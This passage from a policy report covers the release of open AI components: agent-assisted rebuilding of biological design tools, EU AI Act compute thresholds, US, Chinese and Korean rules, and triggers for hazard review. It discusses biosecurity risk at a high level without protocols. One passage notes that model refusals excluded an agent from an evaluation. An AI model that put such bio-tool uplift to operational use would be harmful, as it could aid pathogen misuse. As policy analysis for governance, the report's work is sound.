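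Withholding the weights may not be enough either. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI and the nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether four coding agents could rebuild three biological tools. Each agent received the tool's training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the full paper or only its abstract. The researchers then compared one function of each rebuilt tool with the original.

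All four agents roughly matched the simplest tool, a molecular design program whose code has never been public. Claude Opus 5, when given only the abstract, also matched ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein-design model. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average.

The agents had an easier job than an outsider would, since they received the right data ready to use. They may also have memorized some of ProteinMPNN's public code. Even so, an agent can now provide much of the machine-learning expertise a user once needed to rebuild a simple tool from its published paper and data. Developers of hazardous tools therefore have more reason to restrict new pathogen data along with the weights.

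### Should evaluators test parts or whole systems?

Many specialist tools were safe partly because they were difficult to use, so there is a case for testing them in combination with AI agents. A rating that assumes only experts can run a tool becomes wrong once an agent can run it for anyone. Publishing the tool may then matter more, because it could be the only thing a malicious user still lacks. *Building Barricades* (2026) names the scarcity of open-source design tools among the main technical barriers to one kind of agent-assisted toxin production.

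However, nobody could test every combination. The 1,131 tools that the Global Risk Index team collected already form

1,131 × 1,130 / 2 = 639,015 pairs,

before counting agents or larger groups of tools. Connecting them is also getting easier. *AI for Biologists* (2026) explains that under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking tools to agents, a developer can package a tool once and any compatible agent can use it. The publisher of a tool has no control over which agents those are.

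A company that hosts an agent has much more control, because it can see what the agent does, refuse dangerous work and check its users. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that some companies' policies already limit public access to agents that use biological tools. For example, HLTH (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos 5 to participants in its Project Glasswing security programme and selected biology researchers.

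These checks don't cover an agent that someone runs on their own computers. The open-weight models Cai and colleagues tested were mostly much weaker than the best closed ones, but the gap was small in the later rebuilding test. There, the open-weight Kimi K3's best attempt reached 97.7% of ProteinMPNN's original score. Checks on hosted agents can delay misuse, but a tool's publisher shouldn't assume that every capable agent will have a responsible operator.

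Righetti and colleagues propose a sensible division of work. Developers of hazardous biological tools would verify users instead of relying on filtered data, agent developers would test whether their models can modify or build such tools, and policymakers would strengthen physical checks such as DNA screening, which work no matter which models someone combined.

### Testing with one strong agent

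A publisher could cover much of the risk by testing a hazardous component with one strong, current agent. This would make sense for biological tools at the upper risk levels, and would be a waste of effort for a reranker. The tester would choose a harmless task that needs the same skills as the feared misuse, state the goal in a novice's words, and run the agent with no specialist tool, with the best public tool and with the new one. The main result would be

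added ability = success with the new tool − success with the best public tool.

Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time without a tool, 40% with the best public tool and 45% with the new one. The agent is much more capable with the new tool than with none, but publishing it adds only five percentage points over the best public tool. If the new tool raised success to 80%, the publisher would have a good reason to consider managed access.

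The agent's set-up matters as much as the choice of model. Chan and colleagues note that a biological AI system's capability depends partly on the software that lets a model plan and use tools. About two-thirds of Anthropic's long prompt covered budgeting, delegation, checking results and similar matters. A tester who simply connected a tool to a chatbot could get a falsely reassuring score. Refusals could also produce such a score, so the tester needs an agent that will attempt the task. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had to leave out Claude Fable 5 because of refusals.

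The test would need repeating as agents improve. If a later test showed more danger, the developer of a hosted tool could tighten access and a laboratory could withhold its next version, but nobody could recall weights that were already public. A publisher of open weights should therefore test with the strongest agent available before release and leave a safety margin for better ones. Small laboratories will need help with this, and AISI or a research funder could run the same test for many of them.

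## What does the law require of people who publish components?

The law requires very little before most components are released. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but even there the publisher of an openly licensed embedding model, reranker or transcriber has almost no duties. Publishers of speech synthesisers have more, because the EU now requires machine-readable marks on synthetic audio and bans systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people. Few rules address biological tools, although their misuse could do the most damage. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US government's review of new models requires the developer of a genome model like Evo 2 to test it for misuse before publishing the weights.

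### The EU's test for a general-purpose model

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties for model developers on those who make general-purpose AI models. These are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act has no simple rule for recognising one, so the Commission proposed a test in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

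- Its training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, is greater than 10²³.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. An earlier draft set it at 10²², according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). That threshold would have covered many more small models. The Commission included the second condition because it thinks language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason in a way that no other kind of output does.

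The test is only an indicator, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. Its first example is a component, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP just to transcribe speech. The model meets both conditions but falls outside the category if transcription is all it does well. The Commission reaches the same result for a speech synthesiser and a music generator trained with the same compute. A model that fails the test still qualifies if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

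If an open model qualifies as general-purpose, its developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains. The developer doesn't have to write the technical documentation required for closed models. Safety testing is compulsory only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

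The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Estimating the compute of two components

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

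compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce an output and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

The embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues built it from a Qwen3 language model of the same size, and Qwen's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that all the Qwen3 language models were trained on 36 trillion tokens. The compute for the language model was therefore about

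6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is just over the threshold. The Commission's guidelines give an example of an unnamed language model with the same size and amount of data, with the same result. They also allow an error of 30%, so the true figure could be as low as 0.9 × 10²³, under the threshold.

The larger version of the genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. Arc Institute trained it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, and each nucleotide is one token:

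6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula is less exact for Evo 2 because its unusual design combines two kinds of network, as *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* describes. But the result is 22 times the threshold, so even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion.

Both models meet the compute condition, but neither produces language. The embedding model outputs a vector and Evo 2 outputs DNA sequences. People can't use a string of DNA letters to hold a conversation or explain an idea, though someone could argue that it is text. None of the Commission's examples is a biological model. The closest is a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which the Commission does not count as a general-purpose AI model.

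The table shows how the test applies to the main kinds of component. The figures for the transcriber and the speech synthesiser come from the Commission's examples.

| Component | Training compute, including any base model | Generates language? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1.3 × 10²³ | No, a vector | Outside |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Only "yes" or "no" | Outside, if it can do nothing else well |
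| Transcriber | 10²⁴ | Yes, text | Outside, because its task is narrow |
| Speech synthesiser | 10²⁴ | Yes, speech | Outside, because its task is narrow |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No, DNA | Outside, unless the Commission considers it general |

The test therefore treats a document-search model the same as one that researchers have used to design working viruses, though those viruses infect only bacteria. This is reasonable because the test was meant to measure generality, not hazard.

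The Commission might still decide that Evo 2 is general enough to qualify, since it works across all domains of life and handles many genomic tasks. This would do little for biosecurity. Arc Institute would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and it has already published the data. The Act would not presume that Evo 2 poses systemic risk, because its compute is less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

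The exception for narrow models may not cover the reranker, because it may still be able to write text other than "yes" and "no". A developer who relies on the exception should check this, perhaps by giving the component a few ordinary writing tasks.

### Compute inherited from a base model

Almost all of the embedding model's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP came from training the language model it started as. Zhang and colleagues then trained it on about 150 million pairs of texts, followed by a smaller, higher-quality set. If each pair contained 1,000 tokens, probably an overestimate, the larger set would have added about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.4% of the total. Whether the model meets the compute condition therefore depends on whether the earlier training counts.

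For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission clearly says that a developer who starts from existing weights must include the compute used to produce them. The rule for the 10²³ threshold is unclear. The guidelines count all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", which could mean compute from every training stage or only the latest one.

When the same company does all the training, all of that training probably counts. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Qwen's embedding model might therefore be a later stage of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model that is probably general-purpose, rather than a new model with its own legal status. The guidelines don't discuss companies that turn their own language models into components, but the practical difference is small because Qwen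 would already have to do the paperwork for the language model.

Someone who adapts another company's model becomes responsible for the new version as a general-purpose model only if it changes significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen3-0.6B, a third is about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 12 trillion tokens of further training, around 80 times as much as in the estimate above. A volunteer who adapts an embedding model to a rare language will use far less.

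### The exemption for open components

Most duties in the AI Act fall on companies that sell or run complete AI systems, especially "high-risk" ones used in fields such as recruitment, education and policing. The maker of a high-risk system needs information and technical access from its suppliers, and Article 25(4) normally requires a written agreement in which they promise to provide it.

*What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that publishers of free and open-source components are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* gives the reasoning behind the exemption and adds that developers of open components "should be encouraged" to publish model cards and data sheets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so a publisher can legally ignore this encouragement.

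Suppose a company builds a system that ranks job applications, and uses BGE-M3 to match each CV to the advertisement. The system is high-risk, so the company will have to manage its risks, test it and document it. BAAI, which published BGE-M3, has no obligations to the company, so if the model ranks some groups of applicants unfairly, the company has to discover this itself.

This is a defensible way to divide the work, because BAAI can't know that someone will use its model for recruitment. It also spares volunteers from negotiating contracts with strangers. But many companies may repeat a test that the publisher could have run once. A company that wants better documentation can choose a component that has it or pay a supplier. The high-risk rules may eventually give publishers a commercial reason to write fuller cards.

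Some people who publish models may fall outside the Act altogether. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free. That covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers, but it probably doesn't cover a student who uploads a hobby project.

### Which licences count as open source

Many models that people call open don't meet the legal definition. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's definition requires a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A ban on commercial use or redistribution disqualifies a model. Article 25(4) uses the same phrase, "free and open-source licence", so the Commission would probably interpret it similarly for components.

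Apache 2.0 and MIT clearly qualify. Voxtral's non-commercial licence doesn't, and neither do terms like Google DeepMind's for the AlphaFold 3 weights. Licences that forbid dangerous uses can qualify if the restrictions are proportionate to a serious risk and don't single out groups of people. EmbeddingGemma's separate policy on prohibited uses would need checking against that standard.

The Commission also allows publishers to verify users for safety or security reasons, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. A gated download can therefore still be open source, but managed access usually can't be, because it depends on stopping users from passing the weights on. Under Carter and Butchello's framework for biological tools, every licence above the lowest risk level restricts sharing, so a laboratory that followed it would lose the exemption.

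The laboratory would not lose much. It would need a written agreement with any company that built its tool into a high-risk system, but it would already be signing agreements with users at the upper levels. Still, the law gives a small advantage to publishers who take fewer precautions with a dangerous tool.

### Duties that still apply to open releases

Free and open-source AI systems are generally exempt from the Act, but Osborne lists three exceptions: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, and systems with transparency duties, such as those that generate speech. The EU changed several of the relevant dates in July 2026 through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates for components are now:

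| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices, including some biometric uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Marking synthetic audio, for systems first marketed on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking synthetic audio, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual material of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for biometric systems | 2 December 2027 |

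Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives both dates for synthetic audio. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same deadline for older systems. Older guides, including Osborne's, have the original timetable.

#### Marking synthetic speech

Anyone who provides an AI system that generates synthetic audio must make sure software can recognise the output as artificial. Kyutai TTS, Pocket TTS, Qwen3-TTS and Voxtral all came out before August 2026, so any of them that count as AI systems had to comply by 2 December.

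It isn't obvious which components the duty covers, because it applies to systems, and the Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. A hosted voice service is plainly a system. A download that includes a program for typing text and hearing it spoken, as Pocket TTS does, probably is one too. A bare file of weights may not be, in which case the duty would fall on whoever builds an application with it. The Commission has published guidelines on these transparency duties, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Publishers who are unsure whether the duty applies to them can start with these documents.

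Users of open synthesisers can also switch watermarks off, and compression can destroy them, as Kyutai noted when it left watermarks out. The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. A publisher could therefore probably comply by turning on a good watermark by default, even though a determined user could remove it, but having no watermark would be harder to defend.

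Since 2 August 2026, the person who uses the system has had a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. A fraudster will ignore both duties, which are more likely to affect advertisers, broadcasters and companies with automated phone lines.

#### Sexual deepfakes in a cloned voice

The new ban may matter more to publishers of voice cloners than the marking rule. Lawmakers aimed it mainly at "nudification" apps, but it also covers audio. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council include a credible imitation of a person's voice in their description of realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity.

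The ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to make such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. An unrestricted voice cloner will read any script in any voice, so its publisher could easily meet the second condition. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial online guide to the amendments, puts the maximum penalty at €35 million or 7% of turnover.

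It is uncertain which measures count as reasonable for an open release. The recitals suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A synthesiser doesn't normally refuse anything, and users can delete a filter that runs on their own computers. But the recitals focus on ways to bypass the safeguards without "significant technical modification". They also say that corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system, and they specifically mention open-source releases.

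Withholding the voice encoder would probably count as a strong safeguard under this rule. A publisher who releases the encoder could filter explicit scripts by default and require proof of consent before cloning. Someone who deliberately uses a cloner to make such material breaks the ban regardless of what its publisher did.

#### Biometric uses

The AI Act regulates biometric systems mainly according to how people use them. Since February 2025 it has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images of faces from the internet or security camera footage. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and restricts live face recognition by police in public places.

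None of this prohibits publishing a model that turns faces or voices into vectors. The same model could be used to unlock a phone or to identify everyone at a demonstration, and the Act treats these uses differently. It classes systems for identifying people at a distance as high-risk, along with permitted systems for recognising emotions or sorting people by sensitive characteristics, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

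The high-risk rules for these systems, which include the more demanding requirements for testing and documentation, were due in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Whoever provides the finished system will have to meet them. The publisher's description matters because a system's intended purpose helps determine its category. Someone who packages a face recogniser with a search program and advertises it for finding people in crowds would have trouble claiming to have published a neutral component.

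### The United States

US federal review of new models is voluntary and concentrates on the most capable closed ones. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers of "covered frontier models" to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Mondaq, a legal news publisher, reports that models able to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale prompted the order. The order expressly bars its use to create a licensing requirement.

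In August, the government showed companies the framework for these reviews. It defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. It excludes open models and states that it doesn't restrict those already released. The government decided not to publish the text, so these details come from people who attended the briefings.

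Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at a meeting on 4 August also said they were considering an extension to open-weight models. Such an extension would matter for large chat models, but few components would meet the other conditions. Embedding models and transcribers have no state-of-the-art capability that threatens national security. A leading virus-design model might have one, but the order's benchmarks measure hacking ability, so they would be poor at identifying such a model.

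An earlier order, President Biden's October 2023 executive order, did set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of safety tests. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, Arc Institute announced Evo 2, which was trained with about 22 times as many operations as the biological threshold.

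The revoked US threshold, 10²³, is the same number that the EU later chose for general-purpose models. The US used it to identify biological models that were far too small to count as frontier chat models, while the EU combines it with a language condition that excludes those models. The US rule required companies to file reports but did not stop them from publishing the weights.

### Voice and labelling laws elsewhere

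Some US states protect people's voices directly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, lets people sue over unauthorised imitations of their voice. It can also make someone liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A general voice cloner with many legitimate uses probably doesn't have that purpose. Someone who fine-tunes it to imitate one famous singer and uploads that version under the singer's name is much more likely to be liable.

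China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a label that people can notice and a hidden one in the file's metadata. For audio, the noticeable label can be a spoken statement or a distinctive sound. The measures apply mainly to companies that provide online services to the public. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", from January 2023, also apply to companies that supply the technology behind such services. If these companies offer a way to edit faces or voices, they must prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned. Qwen could have added such a prompt to Qwen3-TTS with little effort, though nobody can enforce it on a downloaded copy.

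South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Businesses that offer generative AI must label its output, and must tell people clearly when synthetic sound, images or video would be hard to distinguish from reality. As in the EU, further safety duties depend on training compute, so a small voice-cloning model can fall under the labelling rule without needing a safety assessment.

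## Where should a hazard threshold for components sit?

A threshold for closer scrutiny should probably depend first on what a component is for, then on how well it works compared with models already public. Existing laws rely more on a model's generality or training compute, and neither is a good guide to how dangerous a voice cloner is. Researchers have proposed four kinds of trigger: training compute, training data, demonstrated capability and function. A trigger only decides which models get a closer look, so some false alarms are acceptable if the review that follows takes little effort.

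### Compute

A compute trigger imposes extra requirements on any model whose estimated training compute exceeds a fixed threshold. Developers can make this estimate before training begins, and outsiders can often check it from the model's size and the amount of training data. The EU uses such thresholds, as did a US order that has since been revoked. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support compute thresholds if regulators design them well, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and a third group would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself.

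GovAI accepts that compute predicts the abilities of chat models well but considers it an open question whether the same is true of biological tools. These tools vary much more than language models, so the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities. GovAI found only three publicly known models that exceeded the US threshold of 10²³ operations.

Later evidence mostly supports GovAI's doubts. Epoch AI thinks data availability and quality limit biological models more than compute does. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that larger models don't consistently outperform smaller ones in several classes of biological model. Compute can also be hard to measure. Epoch AI could find estimates for only a small share of the models in its database, partly because their designs vary so much. Those estimates ranged from 10¹⁷ to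 10²⁴ operations.

For other components, a compute threshold can pick out the wrong models. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter reranker used about 17 times 10²³ operations, counting its base model. Kyutai's Pocket TTS, which clones voices, has only 100 million parameters. By the usual rough formula, it would reach 10²³ only after training on

10²³ / (6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or nearly five times as many as Qwen used for its Qwen3 language models. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the cloner would also catch a great many harmless models.

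Compute may still be useful in combination with other measures. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommends that regulators start with biological models trained either with more than about 10²⁶ operations on very large amounts of biological data, or with less compute on especially sensitive data that isn't widely available. The largest biological training runs that Epoch AI recorded used about a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, so for now only the condition about sensitive data would cover any models.

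Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would let compute raise a model's risk tier but never lower it. They also rate a model's capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest rating decides the tier. A small biological design model could therefore be placed in a high tier because of its field.

### Training data

A data trigger applies stricter rules to models trained on information that could give them hazardous abilities. The most detailed version is the system of Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose for pathogen data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). They reason that computing power and code are easy to get, whereas new laboratory measurements are expensive and take expertise to produce. The National Academies noted in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025)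 that biological tools will probably keep needing large datasets.

There are five levels, and most biological data would be at the lowest.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | None; monitoring is optional |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
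| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity and a physical security key |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use; work in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural strains | Screening before access; the strictest secure environment |

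In a secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the operator forbid the export of weights for models trained there on highly hazardous data. Such a model could never become open-weight, so the data level would also determine the release decision.

The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that withdrawing public data probably wouldn't work and could harm research and public health systems that depend on it. She also thinks most of the data for future biological models doesn't exist yet.

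Controls on data could make some open releases safer. Arc Institute excluded certain viruses from Evo 2's training data, but fine-tuning can restore some of the ability the model lost as a result. If the data needed for such fine-tuning were restricted, a developer who had excluded it could publish the weights with less worry. Restricting data wouldn't help with abilities that a model can learn from data already online.

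Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for hazardous abilities, but they acknowledge that several existing models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. The LessWrong post raises the possibility that models could also learn about pathogens from distantly related organisms. If so, restricting viral data might achieve little. The trigger also does not cover voice cloners or face recognisers, although a similar system could conceivably cover other sensitive data.

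Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's position that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect and respond to outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the timing would have been hard to get right. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

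One solution would be to automatically exempt any newly discovered human virus and let a panel impose restrictions later. Nobody could retrieve the data that laboratories had shared by then, but that risk is probably smaller than the risk of delaying a vaccine.

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Other countries with major biological laboratories would need similar rules, or researchers could avoid the restrictions by producing the data abroad.

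### Demonstrated capability

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model only as far as the evidence shows to be safe. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Depending on the results, a developer would choose one of these options:

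- publish the weights, which would remain appropriate for most models
- give the weights only to verified researchers, if the model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific benefits
- let people use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they never hold the weights
- withhold the model, if no form of release would be safe.

Özcan and colleagues wrote this for advanced general-purpose models, but the same approach would work for components. It is the only one of the four triggers that measures what a model can do. It could flag a tiny model that is unusually good at something dangerous, and it would not flag a large reranker that can only rank passages.

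Even the largest companies find it hard to define a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares how they word theirs for biological risks. One of OpenAI's thresholds depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it considers the wording of its lower biological threshold a poor proxy for the risk.

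OpenAI's wording would be a poor fit for most protein-design models, because a novice can hardly use them without an agent. But its fixed baseline is a good idea, because comparing each new model only with the latest public one can hide a long series of small increases. Developers could report both comparisons for components they already have to test.

The time and money needed for testing vary widely. Baroudi and colleagues needed about 12 hours of listening to compare voice cloners, whereas Anthropic's protein-design agents had a computing budget of $10,000 for a single target, before any laboratory work. For the worst biological hazards, a direct test may not be feasible. GovAI thinks it would probably be too dangerous and too costly to design a new virus and then measure how virulent it is.

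Developers can replace hazardous tests with harmless substitutes. The biosecurity evaluation of Evo 2, for example, reused ProteinGym, an existing computer benchmark (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*). Such tests are cheap and safe but can't confirm that a design would work in a living organism. GovAI suggests that governments begin by searching published papers for evidence of dangerous abilities. This is also cheap, but the weights may already be public when a paper appears, so the search would mostly inform decisions about later models.

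A capability trigger also needs a rule for models that nobody has tested. Toh and Jain would allow regulators to place such a model one tier higher until the developer supplies evidence. This would give developers a strong incentive to test, but regulators should apply it to components only where there is some other sign of danger. Otherwise a volunteer who published an embedding model for a rare language would face restrictions for not running a test that the model didn't need.

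### Function

A function trigger is a short list of purposes that prompt a review whatever the model's size. Pannu and colleagues base their list for biology on decades of oversight of laboratory research that could be misused. It covers 13 outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and gives priority to those that could cause a pandemic. When they wrote, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the corresponding AI abilities.

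Pannu and colleagues prefer this to a list of named pathogens. Biologists can transfer traits between organisms, and a list can make people overlook new dangers. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also considered functions, such as predicting mutations, when they rated biological tools.

For components in general, a short list might contain:

- copying a particular person's voice
- identifying people from their face or voice, or working out exactly where someone took a photo
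- predicting or designing traits that make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

A publisher could check a model against this list in a minute, and most embedding models, rerankers and transcribers would need no further review. The list would flag Pocket TTS for review despite its small size. Partnership on AI's guidance is already similar in that it puts text-to-speech and scientific models on the same level as chatbots.

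But models with the same function, such as a crude voice cloner from 2019 and Qwen3-TTS, can differ in how well they perform it, so the list can only be used to start a review. Developers might also describe a model narrowly to keep it off the list. Toh and Jain address this by never letting a declared purpose lower the tier that a model's capability requires.

The list can miss hazards that arise only in combination. *From capability uplift to capability governance* recommends checking whether combining data, models and other components creates new speed, scale, access or autonomy. Chan and colleagues rate protein design as a moderate risk on its own and a higher one when the user is an insider, can order synthetic DNA or has an AI agent to carry out the work. A publisher can't predict every combination but can at least test a listed biological tool with one strong agent.

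Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, describe an "embargo window" that could follow a trigger. The developer would hold back the model while outside experts examined it and defenders prepared. At the start, the developer would state in writing which function caused concern, what evidence would allow release, who would evaluate the model and who would decide. The window might close when auditors finished their work or DNA suppliers updated their screening.

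They note that the 30 days of early access in the US government's voluntary scheme would be a poor guide for biology, where an assessment may take weeks or months. They also warn that a company could use an embargo to protect its market position. Written exit criteria make this harder, because outsiders can see whether the developer has met them.

### How the triggers sort real components

Thresholds based on compute, data and function classify the same models differently. The table uses 10²³ operations as the compute threshold and the three purposes above as the function threshold. A model meets the data threshold if its training set included the kinds of data that Bloomfield and colleagues place above level 0, even though their rules would exempt existing data.

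| Component | Compute | Data | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Pocket TTS | Almost certainly not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Flagged | Not flagged, because Arc Institute excluded the relevant viruses | Unclear, because it is a general genome model |
| A small model that predicts immune escape from new laboratory measurements | Probably not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

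Capability isn't in the table because someone would have to test for it first. That is the main reason to start with function, which takes almost no effort to check, and to test only the models on the list. For biological tools, sensitive training data should also prompt a review, since a general model may have hazardous abilities outside its stated purpose. Compute adds little for components, though it might help a regulator notice a very large biological model like Evo 2.

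### Exempt components, test them all or scale the scrutiny?

People who want to exempt components by default can point out that most are harmless and that even light requirements add up. Some of the volunteers and university groups who make components would choose not to publish them rather than do new paperwork, and other scientists would then be unable to check or build on their work. The framework by Tse and colleagues is roughly consistent with this position, since it covers only general-purpose models near the frontier.

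Restraint by one developer may also achieve little if others publish anyway. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Within weeks of their release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Users who want a model quickly may choose the less careful publisher. This argument is weaker when a component depends on data that nobody else has, because a competitor can't easily produce a substitute.

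The main problem with a blanket exemption for components is that it would include dangerous ones, such as a voice cloner or a virus-design model. If either turned out to be much more harmful than expected, the publisher couldn't recall the released weights. Defining the exemption by what a model isn't (for example, not general-purpose) offers no protection against this.

Applying one standard to every model would avoid that mistake. Publishers don't always know what their models can do, as OpenAI admitted about Whisper. A single standard would also remove the incentive to label a hazardous model as a harmless component. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that without a universal standard for open-weight models in general, the public has to rely on each developer's word. However, they want stricter conditions for more advanced systems rather than the same tests for all.

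Reviewing every component would take more work than the benefit justifies. A specialist who spent one week on each of the 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's latest survey would need 23 years. Public repositories such as Hugging Face host millions of other models, and many of the tests wouldn't apply to them. Reviewers who had to process all these models would have less time for the few that could cause a disaster.

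The third position is to scale scrutiny to hazard, and a simple calculation shows why this makes sense. Suppose a model has a probability p of adding a serious hazard that would cause harm H if the developer published it. A review costs c, including any delay, and has a probability d of preventing the harm. The review is worthwhile if

p × d × H > c.

Take a review that costs $20,000 and works half the time. These figures are invented, but they show how much the size of the harm matters:

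- Reranker: a 1 in 100 chance of $100,000 in harm gives 0.01 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $500, far less than the review costs.
- Virus-design model: a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 billion in harm gives 0.0001 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $500,000, or 25 times the cost.

The virus-design model deserves a review even though it is 100 times less likely to be hazardous. The case for a review is even stronger because a laboratory can later release a model it wrongly withheld but cannot recall one it wrongly published.

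Critics can fairly object that nobody knows p or H for a new biological tool. Even experts present the risk very differently. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports from 2025, one by the National Academies on biological design tools and one by RAND on language models. Both found that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise, but RAND presented the risk as much more urgent. A developer who wants to publish will favour the lower estimate.

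Toh and Jain would therefore have an independent body assign the tiers. Assigning them this way would be too slow for every component on Hugging Face but quite feasible for the small number on a function list. With that addition, scaling scrutiny to hazard seems clearly better than the alternatives, because it only requires estimates good enough to tell a reranker from a virus-design model.

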